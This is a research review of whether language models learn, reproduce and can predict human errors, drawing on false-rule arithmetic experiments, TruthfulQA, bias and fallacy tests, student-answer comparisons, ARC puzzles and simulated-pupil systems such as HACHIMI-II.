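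Another experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to a product. Larger tables take more information to describe, so they should have given the correct answer a bigger advantage. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer in the training data, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% with one number in the table to 71.8% with 64, but it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he counted every wrong answer the table could produce. The models hadn't fully learned the larger tables, so they spread probability over several of the possible wrong answers.

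Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claims that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system and that this preference appears at every model size. He also withdrew the claim that models give consistent errors more probability than correct answers.

The table with only one number is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer scored above 50% against it at every model size, with 62.6% for the smallest model and 55.6% for the largest. Each problem had only one wrong solution, about as long as the correct one, so neither splitting nor length can explain this. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no further explanation for the result.

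One possible explanation is that this rule, which adds a fixed number to a product, is harder to compute than the correct one. It seems to require finding the product first and then altering it. Someone who replaces a(b + c) with ab + c skips a multiplication, so that false rule is no harder than the correct one. A model with limited ability might learn the product before the adjustment, which would fit the larger advantage in smaller models. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a model could also learn the altered products directly.

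### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Krestnikov's more recent experiments vary how easily a model can predict which wrong answer will appear. The last digit of a number in the problem determines which of ten fixed numbers a program adds to the correct product. For example, the answer might be 6 too high whenever that digit is 4 and 3 too low whenever it is 7. A model can learn this rule and use it to predict the wrong answer to a new problem.

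The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on new problems after training. In each condition, half of the training solutions were correct, so a model that copied the training frequencies would give correct answers about 50% of the time.

| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54–57% |
| One false rule for each type of problem | 49–51% |
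| Ten fixed numbers, chosen by one digit | 43–45% |
| Ten fixed numbers, chosen by the sum of two or three digits | 48–49% |

The program used the sum of two or three digits only for the models with 418 and 474 million parameters. The models learned these harder rules less well than the one-digit rule. The results suggest that the predictability of the errors matters more than the amount of information needed to describe them.

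The evidence doesn't establish that models prefer a false system once they can learn it. A share below 50% could mean that the model has moved probability to the false rule, or just that it gives the correct answer less probability, perhaps because it has learned the arithmetic less well. Krestnikov saved only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models, so he can't tell which happened. The random and one-digit conditions also used different problems, which might have affected how well the models learned arithmetic.

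The correct answer was also still more likely than the one-digit rule's wrong answer. When Krestnikov compared only these two answers in the 474-million-parameter model, the correct one had about 65% of the probability. Combined with the model's overall share, this implies roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the rule's answer and 32% for other wrong answers. An ideal predictor would split all the probability equally between the first two, so the model had only partly learned the false rule.

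Nobody appears to have replicated these results independently, and Krestnikov trained at most two models per condition at the billion-parameter sizes. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the network's design. On new problems, a 413-million-parameter model based on GPT-2 had a share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a similarly sized model based on the newer Qwen3 design.

### When the text identifies the writer

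Zhang, Abreu and Krestnikov gave their models questions that contained little or no information about who was writing. Real text often contains such clues, and a model that can use them doesn't have to combine everyone's answers into a single vote. In the earlier subtraction example, one faulty answer made the pupil's next faulty answer very likely. Lowering the temperature would then make the model give that second answer almost every time, which would remove the pupil's slips but keep the bug.

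*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn which writers tend to be right. Small transformers were trained on equations that each began with the name of a simulated writer. Each mathematical symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%.

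The training data contained four symbols but showed some writers using only three of them. Joshi and colleagues asked the model to predict how those writers would use the fourth. If the other writers included a group who were truthful about everything, the model tended to predict true answers for those who had been truthful with the other three symbols and false answers for those who hadn't.

When the other writers were each truthful about only two of the symbols, the model instead tended to predict false answers, even for the most truthful of the new writers. The training writer with the most similar record was wrong about the fourth symbol, and the model seems to have predicted the same error. It had learned which writers resembled one another, which led it to true answers only when truthful writers formed a recognisable group.

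This task was easier than identifying real writers, because every equation began with a name. The true and false answers were also about equally easy to calculate, whereas many human errors are shortcuts.

### When later text reveals the error

Most of these experiments also leave out the other clue, a correction. One paper in the series *Physics of Language Models* tested what happens when corrections immediately follow errors in the training text. The researchers used computer-generated word problems in which some quantities have to be calculated before others. At the start of each solution step, their program sometimes named a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, added a marker meaning "go back", and then continued. It could insert several errors in a row.

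Training on these errors made the models more accurate. The researchers trained one set of models on problems that needed at most 15 operations and tested them on problems that needed 23. Accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and 94% after training on solutions where the program had inserted an error with probability 0.5 at each opportunity. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the text with errors covered fewer problems.

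The models also made far fewer errors than their training text contained. At an insertion probability of 0.2, a model that reproduced the training frequencies would make about one error for every four steps, but the models averaged fewer than 0.3 errors per problem. The researchers point out that the inserted errors were random and that correct steps remained more likely. Suppose two correct next steps and eight wrong ones are possible. Even if half of the training examples continue with an error, each correct step has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so sampling at a low temperature favours the correct steps.

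The researchers tried ignoring the model's predictions of the wrong steps during training, so that it learned only from the corrections, but found this generally unnecessary. Average accuracy at an insertion probability of 0.5 was 97.7% with this change and 97.5% without it. A model can therefore learn to predict random errors without making many of them itself, provided the text clearly marks them as errors.

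*RetrySQL* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. Further training on solutions that contained errors and their corrections improved its accuracy more than further training on error-free solutions.

These errors were random, so the experiments don't show whether corrections would also help against a consistent false rule. When Krestnikov added later steps that checked the results of such a rule, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 60.5% of comparisons, up from 51.4% without the checks. The smallest model's figure rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. He measured only pair accuracy in this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

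Corrections in ordinary text are usually less helpful than those in the experiments. Someone who notices an error while writing an article will normally delete it, according to the paper on the word-problem experiments, so the finished text contains neither the error nor the correction. An error the writer misses may stay uncorrected, or someone else may correct it on a different page.

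## Do language models make the errors that people share?

A base model with low log-loss should assign a popular wrong answer a probability close to its frequency in people's writing. Researchers have looked for signs of this by asking models ordinary questions, without telling them to imitate anyone, and comparing the models' wrong answers with people's. Most of these experiments used models with some post-training, which complicates the comparison because it can change which errors a model makes.

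### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two judges who are equally accurate may fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones. To tell these cases apart, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people. They call it error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

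The judges agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 if they agree as often as two judges with unrelated errors would, and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose each judge is right on 90% of the questions and they agree on 88%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. This gives

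κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33.

Here both judges are wrong on 4% of the questions, four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%.

κ is hard to interpret when a model is much more accurate than the people. If a person gets 60% of the questions right and a model gets 95%, κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the person also missed every question that the model missed. κ also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If a person answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem and a model answers 15, they count as agreeing. Most studies of language models therefore look at the wrong answers themselves. Even identical wrong answers wouldn't prove that a model reasons as people do, since different procedures can produce them, as with the subtraction bug.

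Geirhos and colleagues found that κ between people and image classifiers was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that gave one object the texture of another. The classifiers agreed with one another more than people did. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos later tested Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from descriptions, on 17 sets of mostly distorted images. They found a κ of 0.31 between people and Imagen, compared with 0.21 between people and a standard classifier. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues put the agreement between people at about 0.39.

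Imagen differs from ordinary classifiers in its size and training data as well as in learning to generate data, so we can't tell from Imagen alone whether learning to generate data makes a network's errors more human. The answer would be relevant to next-token predictors, which also learn to generate their data. When Chang Ortega and colleagues varied only the training objective, error consistency was highest for a mixture of learning to model images and learning to label them.

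### Popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the model's training text. A better predictor should produce more of these falsehoods, even as it makes fewer other errors, such as mistakes in long multiplication.

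Within each family of models tested, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

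Part of the decline in truthfulness with size could come from the scoring, which counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful. Small models gave more of these answers. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that scored the probabilities of fixed true and false answers, so vagueness can't explain the whole decline. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems to have worked mainly by making GPT-3 vaguer. Only 21% of its answers with this prompt were both true and informative, and prompts had no significant effect on that percentage.

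Lin and colleagues also chose many of the questions by testing them on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. This would make that model look worse than others. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that larger models were also less truthful in the GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 families. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same sentence structure but no misconception. Both results suggest that the larger models had learned the misconceptions, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies the trend as unwanted imitation of the training text.

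The experiment can't show whether the models repeated myths as often as people do. The participant who scored 94% had internet access and about two minutes per question, so this figure doesn't measure how many people believe the myths. Lin and colleagues also generated the written answers at temperature 0, which hides how much probability the models gave to each myth.

Truthfulness no longer falls with size as it did in 2021. Lin and colleagues added an appendix with results for several newer models, including some with post-training. These models did better but remained well below the human participant. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the base version was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that post-training then improved it greatly. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

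### Intuitive wrong answers

Unlike a misconception, the wrong answer to a new puzzle can't be copied from earlier text. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models on 150 new puzzles, a third of them based on the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the intuitive answer is 40. In other puzzles, something doubles every day, and people tend to halve the total time instead of going back one day.

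| | Intuitive wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (a smaller model) | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that few people would, such as "a lot" when asked how many days something takes. As models grew, intuitive answers replaced these odd ones, reaching 70–90% of responses in the davinci family, but they nearly disappeared in the chat models.

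Hagendorff and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so the rate of 80% doesn't show that davinci-003 was more prone to the error than people. At this temperature, a model that assigned a probability of 55% to the intuitive answer on every puzzle, matching the human participants, would produce that answer 100% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a model that predicts the human answers well, though it doesn't establish that davinci-003 did so.

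The size of base models alone also can't explain the rise, because davinci-003 wasn't a base model. OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback. The fall from 80% to 15% is better evidence about the effect of training, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation, and the two were probably of similar size.

Unlike earlier models, the chat models usually wrote out their reasoning. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28%. Most of the remaining answers were wrong in other ways. When they told the chat models to answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, and ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the puzzles. The chat models must therefore also have been better at producing the right answer immediately.

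Solved examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Seven other puzzles of the doubling type, with their solutions, raised davinci-003's accuracy on that type from 12% to 92%. It took 30 solved examples to raise its accuracy on the bat-and-ball type from 0% to about 78%. Perhaps the chat models' training data contained enough such puzzles to have the same effect, but OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to check.

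Hagendorff and colleagues also used questions with a false detail, such as which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but the natural answer is "Antoni Gaudí". They counted this answer as intuitive only if the model gave the right city when asked separately. The model davinci-003 overlooked the false detail in 72% of such questions, compared with 64% for people. This is sensible behaviour for a predictor of human text, since most people who answer such a question will write "Gaudí".

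*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found on the classic tests. It also describes an earlier study in which many wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce, for example because the model had miscalculated.

Other biases have persisted. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, with closely matched models that don't. The reasoning models were no less biased. Anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. Four other biases tended to go in the opposite direction from the human ones across seven models. A model can therefore be biased without sharing the human bias, and a test that measures only the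 size of a bias would miss this.

### Fallacies predicted by a theory

Famous puzzles are poor tests of current models because their solutions are widely available online. Researchers can use a theory of human reasoning to generate unlimited new problems and predict the wrong answer people would give to each. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) does this with the erotetic theory, which holds that people reason by asking questions and answering them.

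Suppose someone is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and you then learn that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever. This doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) describes a theory in which people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two cases holds, take the second as its answer, and then drop the other case too early.

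Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They put the problems into 12 invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust is "transmuting", and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. For each model they calculated

fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the theory's prediction / all wrong answers.

This share tended to be higher for stronger models. Its rank correlation with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was 0.36 (0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly). For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, its rank correlation with compute was 0.49. Stronger models were not correct more often on these problems, so the difference was in which errors they made.

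Reversing the order of the statements significantly reduced the fallacies of most models, an effect that psychologists also find in people. If you learn first that someone is quiet, you don't yet have a question for that fact to answer. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of the fallacious answers became correct. Some of these answers might have changed on any second attempt, but this wouldn't explain a fall in the overall rate of fallacies.

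A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained, and Richardson and colleagues make no claim about what causes the correlation. They compared the models with a theory's predictions and did not collect human answers to the same 383 problems. Earlier experiments support the theory, including one in which 60% of people endorsed a fallacy of this kind, but the generated problems can be more complicated than those psychologists have tested. It is therefore uncertain how often people would give the predicted wrong answers.

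### The wrong options that pupils choose

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared language models with real students. They collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. On average, 60.5% of students answered correctly. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

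The researchers compared the probability that a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. When the prompt listed all the options and the model had to pick a letter, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 for the five models with at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the prompt contained only the question and the researchers measured how likely the model was to write out each option.

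The lower figures seem more relevant to predicting free text, where a pupil's possible answers aren't listed. But they may understate what the models had learned. Liu and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each option so that long options wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and this average isn't the probability the model gave to the whole answer.

When a model answered incorrectly, it picked the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The smallest Qwen model reached 52%, so size made little difference.

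Students who get a question wrong don't all choose the same option, so a rate of 50–59% is higher than it may sound. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last, so only 46% of the students who are wrong choose the most common wrong option. A model that chose it 55% of the time when it was wrong on such questions would do so more often than those students. The models' wrong choices thus look fairly human, but their probabilities are a much poorer guide to how many students will choose each option.

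### Errors on unfamiliar puzzles

Multiple-choice questions limit the errors that anyone can make. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which have a huge number of possible wrong answers. In each puzzle, a person or model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

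In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Of the wrong answers that the researchers' programs reproduced, the most frequent was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

To find such rules automatically, LeGris and colleagues started from a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or model had given. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors they examined, which came from more than a thousand people. They also found one for 51–63% of the errors made by two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and they ran the second at three levels of reasoning effort.

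People and models made many of the same kinds of errors. Both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. The programs that reproduced human errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5% when the researchers used the same method to reproduce correct answers. People and models also adopted rules that explained only some of the examples. The most common error was to base the answer on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how often it occurs. This error made up 45% of the human errors that the programs reproduced and between 43% and 64% of each model's.

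The differences appeared in the details:

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors whose program adds arithmetic, such as doubling a number | about 5% | 10–16% |
| Errors whose program skips one drawing or colouring step | about 12% | 2–9% |
| Rank correlation of success rates across puzzles, with the models | 0.30–0.34 | 0.49–0.82 |

As the last row shows, puzzles that were hard for one model tended to be hard for another, but that tendency was much weaker between models and people. A model can therefore make human kinds of error on puzzles that people find easy, which κ would count as disagreement.

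LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, the classifiers picked out the model's error 65–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They weren't reliably better than guessing for the two model settings that were more accurate than people. The classifiers used only simple counts of the operations in each program, so a more detailed description might separate the errors better.

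About half of the human errors and more than a third of the models' errors remain unexplained, and these may resemble each other less than the explained ones do. A language model proposed the changes to the program, which may also have favoured errors that are natural for language models. The method starts from the correct program to keep the search manageable, so its success is not evidence that people or models first found the correct rule and then departed from it.

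### Copying, shortcuts and post-training

Copying from text is the simplest explanation for the myths in TruthfulQA, where larger models answered the control questions better and the myth questions worse. It can't directly explain the 40-cent camera, the cosmic dust or a new wrong grid. But a model can learn faulty procedures as well as false sentences from human text. Many web pages discuss the bat-and-ball problem, and the transformers in Krestnikov's experiments learned consistent false rules from worked solutions.

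A network may also arrive at the same shortcut as people without learning it from them, because the shortcut takes less computation. The best evidence for this is from the ARC experiment, where the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 29% shorter than those for correct answers at low reasoning effort, but only 19% shorter at high effort. The network and its training text were the same at both effort levels, so copying can't account for the difference. Using less computation led to simpler rules, as expected if the model settled on the first rule that seemed good enough.

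Anchoring doesn't fit this explanation, since *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found it just as strong after much more reasoning. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), attributes human-like biases in language models to both the training data and the networks' design. To separate these two causes, researchers could remove a particular faulty procedure from the training text, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still made the errors that the procedure produces.

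The effect of post-training depends on the error. Post-training greatly reduced the intuitive answers of OpenAI's models and the myths repeated by GPT-4. But in *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning strengthened three other human biases in models such as Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5: the certainty effect (a preference for guaranteed outcomes), belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and the decoy effect (where adding an inferior option changes people's choice between the others).

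In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. They measured a bias by asking a question with and without the element that triggers it, such as an irrelevant number. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, −1 is the strongest in the opposite direction, and 0 means no systematic effect.

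| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models showed almost no bias, and only one of their six scores differed significantly from zero. After tuning, T5 was biased in the human direction on all three measures, while OLMo was biased in the opposite direction on two.

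A base model that answers at random also scores about zero, so these scores don't show that the base models reasoned well. Instruction tuning may have created the biases, or it may have revealed existing ones by making the models answer the questions properly.

To test whether instruction data caused the biases, the researchers trained OLMo on the instruction data used for T5, and T5 on the data used for OLMo, with three random seeds each. They measured 32 biases in every version. The models grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

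A score of 0.10 still means that the groups overlapped a lot, and some biases changed substantially when only the random seed changed. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text, and T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. The swap therefore suggests that a model's pattern of biases depends more on its base model than on its instruction data, but it doesn't show that the biases came from errors in human writing.

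## Can a capable model predict the errors of a less capable person?

A model can make the same kinds of errors as people without being able to predict which error a particular person will make. To predict this, it has to combine the question with evidence about the person, as a teacher does when she expects one pupil to get a sum wrong and another to get it right. A next-token predictor faces this task whenever a pupil's work appears in its training text.

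Nearly all the direct tests use a post-trained model. Researchers tell it to act as a third-grader, or describe a pupil and ask what the pupil will answer. A base model needs no such instruction, since it can continue a page of the pupil's sums. The two kinds of model may behave very differently, because post-training rewards correct and helpful answers. A post-trained model that fails to play a weak pupil may still contain what it needs to predict that pupil's errors.

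### The competence paradox

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a broadly capable model to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. They argue that the model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice. Its errors may then be superficial changes to an expert's solution rather than the result of a stable misconception.

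Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated pupil, which the subtraction bug illustrates. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger should write 26 for 52 − 38 and 44 for 63 − 27. The pupil's explanations should fit that rule. The pupil should also get 58 − 31 right, because the bug makes no difference there. To make this testable, Yuan and colleagues want every simulation to come with a statement of what the pupil knows, where the errors come from and whether teaching changes them.

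Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Predicting an error also doesn't require unknowing the right answer. A chess coach can foresee a beginner's blunder without forgetting how to play, and a predictor that knows the right answer only has to give the pupil's wrong answer a high enough probability. The paradox therefore doesn't prevent prediction in principle. Other researchers have measured how often a model's own knowledge shows through in practice.

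### Simulated children who know too much

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children that teachers use to practise questioning. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, has the subtraction bug and has just written 325 − 74 = 351 instead of 251. According to the instructions given to the model playing him, he doesn't understand borrowing, and he returns to his own method on the next problem even if the teacher explains the right one.

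A model was simulating Raphael, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. When a teacher asked how many apples he would have if she took 30 from 325, the model correctly answered 295. Raphael should have said 315, because he would take 2 from 3 in the tens column. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, a type of competence leakage. In another conversation, the simulated Raphael volunteered an explanation of his own bug. They call this metacognition leakage, since a child with the bug shouldn't be able to diagnose it.

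Human annotators found 488 departures from the assigned profiles among 3,339 replies by simulated children. GPT-4o played the first-grader, and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two children.

| Simulated child | Departures from the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade, addition | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Third grade, subtraction | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Fifth grade, science | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

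Leakage accounts for most departures from the profile in subtraction and science, but for no more than 44% in addition. In the remaining cases, the simulated child lacked knowledge that the profile included or failed to match the profile in some other way. These figures don't measure how often simulations fail, because the researchers chose only conversations in which annotators had found at least one departure.

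They then tested whether GPT-5.3-chat would leak again in situations where it had leaked before. Given only the teacher's last question, it departed from the profile 61.7% of the time in subtraction and 21.6% in science. Given the original conversation as well, it did so about 90% of the time in subtraction and 37–47% in science, depending on how the prompt presented the conversation. When the model generated all of the child's earlier replies afresh, the rates were 70% in subtraction and 33% in science. The samples may be small, since the published percentages would fit as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times.

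Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, the need to respond to the teacher competes with the need to keep the misconception. Another possible reason is that some of the simulated child's earlier replies in the original conversations may already have been too competent. Such a reply is evidence that the speaker can subtract, so a good next-token predictor should continue with competent replies. This would fit the lower rates when the model regenerated the earlier replies.

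More capable models generally leaked less often, but the comparison put GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage because the researchers had selected situations where it had failed. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with high reasoning effort than with none on isolated questions, but worse when it had a conversation to follow. Perhaps it worked out the right answer while reasoning, which made the answer harder to leave out.

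The standard in this study is a written profile of a pupil named Raphael, and no real child took part. Raphael must never learn from the teacher, although a real third-grader might. The results therefore measure how well models follow a description of a pupil, which is related to predicting a real pupil but easier to specify.

### Predicting the pupil instead of playing one

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, argue that the instruction to play a role is itself part of the problem. A model told to act as a weak pupil has to suppress what it knows. If it is asked what a particular pupil will do next, it can use that knowledge. Their system, also called HACHIMI-II, makes the prediction in four steps:

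1. The model summarises the pupil in the third person, using 20 or 30 earlier answers and a matching character from a collection of invented pupils.
2. It predicts how this pupil will approach the current question, including whether the pupil will make an error, at which step and of what kind.
3. A fixed program converts the prediction into constraints, such as a maximum length or a requirement to include the predicted error.
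4. The model writes the pupil's answer, and the system checks it against the constraints.

In one question, a student walks between two towns 300 metres apart, going at 10 metres a minute and returning at 15. The trip takes 30 minutes one way and 20 the other, so the average speed is 600/50 = 12 metres a minute. The real pupil being simulated had answered 80% of earlier questions correctly but only 43% of word problems. HACHIMI-II predicted that this pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The same model answered 12 under all three role-play methods used for comparison, two of which included the pupil's history. The pupil did get the question wrong, but the dataset records only whether an answer was correct, so we don't know whether the pupil wrote 12.5.

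The main test has the same limitation. It counts the predictor as agreeing with the pupil if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

| Questions | Real pupils' accuracy | Agreement, best role-play method | Agreement, HACHIMI-II | Agreement from always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-grade mathematics | 83% | 53% | 75% | 83% |
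| Eedi, a set of mathematics questions | 57% | 52% | 61% | 57% |
| ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam (science) | 39% | 48% | 63% | 61% |

HACHIMI-II clearly beats role-play on all three sets. But agreement means little when most answers have the same outcome, as the last column, calculated from the pupils' accuracy, shows. A prediction that every Chinese third-grader would get every question right would match their results more often than HACHIMI-II does. On the other two sets, HACHIMI-II beats the equivalent guess by only two or three percentage points.

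Error consistency (κ) corrects for chance agreement. Calculated over each whole set, it is about 0.12, 0.19 and 0.22 for HACHIMI-II, and below 0.1 for all the role-play methods. HACHIMI-II therefore predicts which questions a pupil will get wrong only a little better than chance.

HACHIMI-II does much better at telling strong pupils from weak ones. The rank correlation between pupils' real and predicted accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.70, whereas a constant guess would give every pupil the same score. On the Brazilian exam, the weakest third of pupils answered 22% of questions correctly. HACHIMI-II predicted 15%, and the role-play methods predicted 78–83%.

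The Brazilian results fit the idea of competence leakage, since the simulated pupils did far better than the real ones. The Chinese results don't, because the role-played pupils got about 50% right and the real ones got 83%. Jiang and colleagues describe the role-play methods as portraying one generic student at a level set by the model and the prompt. That explains both results better than leakage alone, because a generic student can be too weak as well as too strong.

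### Matching the error itself

Jiang and colleagues also used transcripts of real tutoring sessions. The system had to write the learner's next turn, given the conversation up to that point. Another model, GPT-5.4, compared the predicted turn with the learner's real one. It counted an error as reproduced if the prediction contained an error of the same type, at the same stage of the solution and with the same apparent cause.

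In one session, a learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. HACHIMI-II predicted this exact error, while all four role-play methods gave the correct answer, 3n − 12. In the larger set of transcripts, which has 17,256 turns, HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of real errors, compared with 17.2% for the best role-play method. In a set of 917 turns from Khan Academy, it reproduced 56.5%, compared with 11.0%.

The higher figure partly reflects how many errors the system made. On the Khan Academy transcripts, it made errors more than twice as often as the real learners, and only a third of its errors came at turns where the real learner also made one. If a simulated learner is wrong about half the time, its errors will coincide with many real ones. HACHIMI-II's result on the larger set is more convincing, because it made slightly fewer errors than the real learners and about 61% of its errors came at turns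 where the real learner also erred.

Role-play had the opposite problem. When the real learner made an error, the simulated learner made none 82–93% of the time. A next-token predictor that behaved like this would have a high loss on those turns because it would give too little probability to what the learner wrote.

### Does the prediction depend on the solution?

Jiang and colleagues claim that a model needs the correct solution to predict where a learner will depart from it. They therefore see competence as an advantage in prediction, even though it spoils role-play. This is a strong form of the compute-then-distort view.

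In their own example, a predictor can get 12.5 by averaging 10 and 15 without computing 12, so emulation would be enough. As with the subtraction bug, the correct method is useful mainly for recognising the pupils who can solve the problem and predicting their answers.

The experiments don't test the claim either. The researchers ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the second step, in which the model predicts how the pupil will handle the current question, had the largest effect. Predicted accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, while actual accuracy was 39%. The share of errors the system reproduced fell from 31.5% to 9.9% on the larger set of transcripts and from 56.5% to 7.7% on the Khan Academy ones.

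These results show that it helps to make the model decide explicitly whether and how a pupil will go wrong. They don't show that the model needs to know the solution to make that decision, since every version of the system used the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, with the same knowledge. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's predictions on questions it can and can't solve, or by replacing it with a weaker model.

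The ablations also give some reason to doubt that third-person wording helps. The version without the second step still described the pupil in the third person, but on the Brazilian exam and the Eedi questions its predicted scores were about as far from the real distribution of pupils' scores as those from role-play with the same description. On the Chinese questions, removing the step raised agreement from 75% to 78%, because the system then predicted more correct answers and most real answers were correct.

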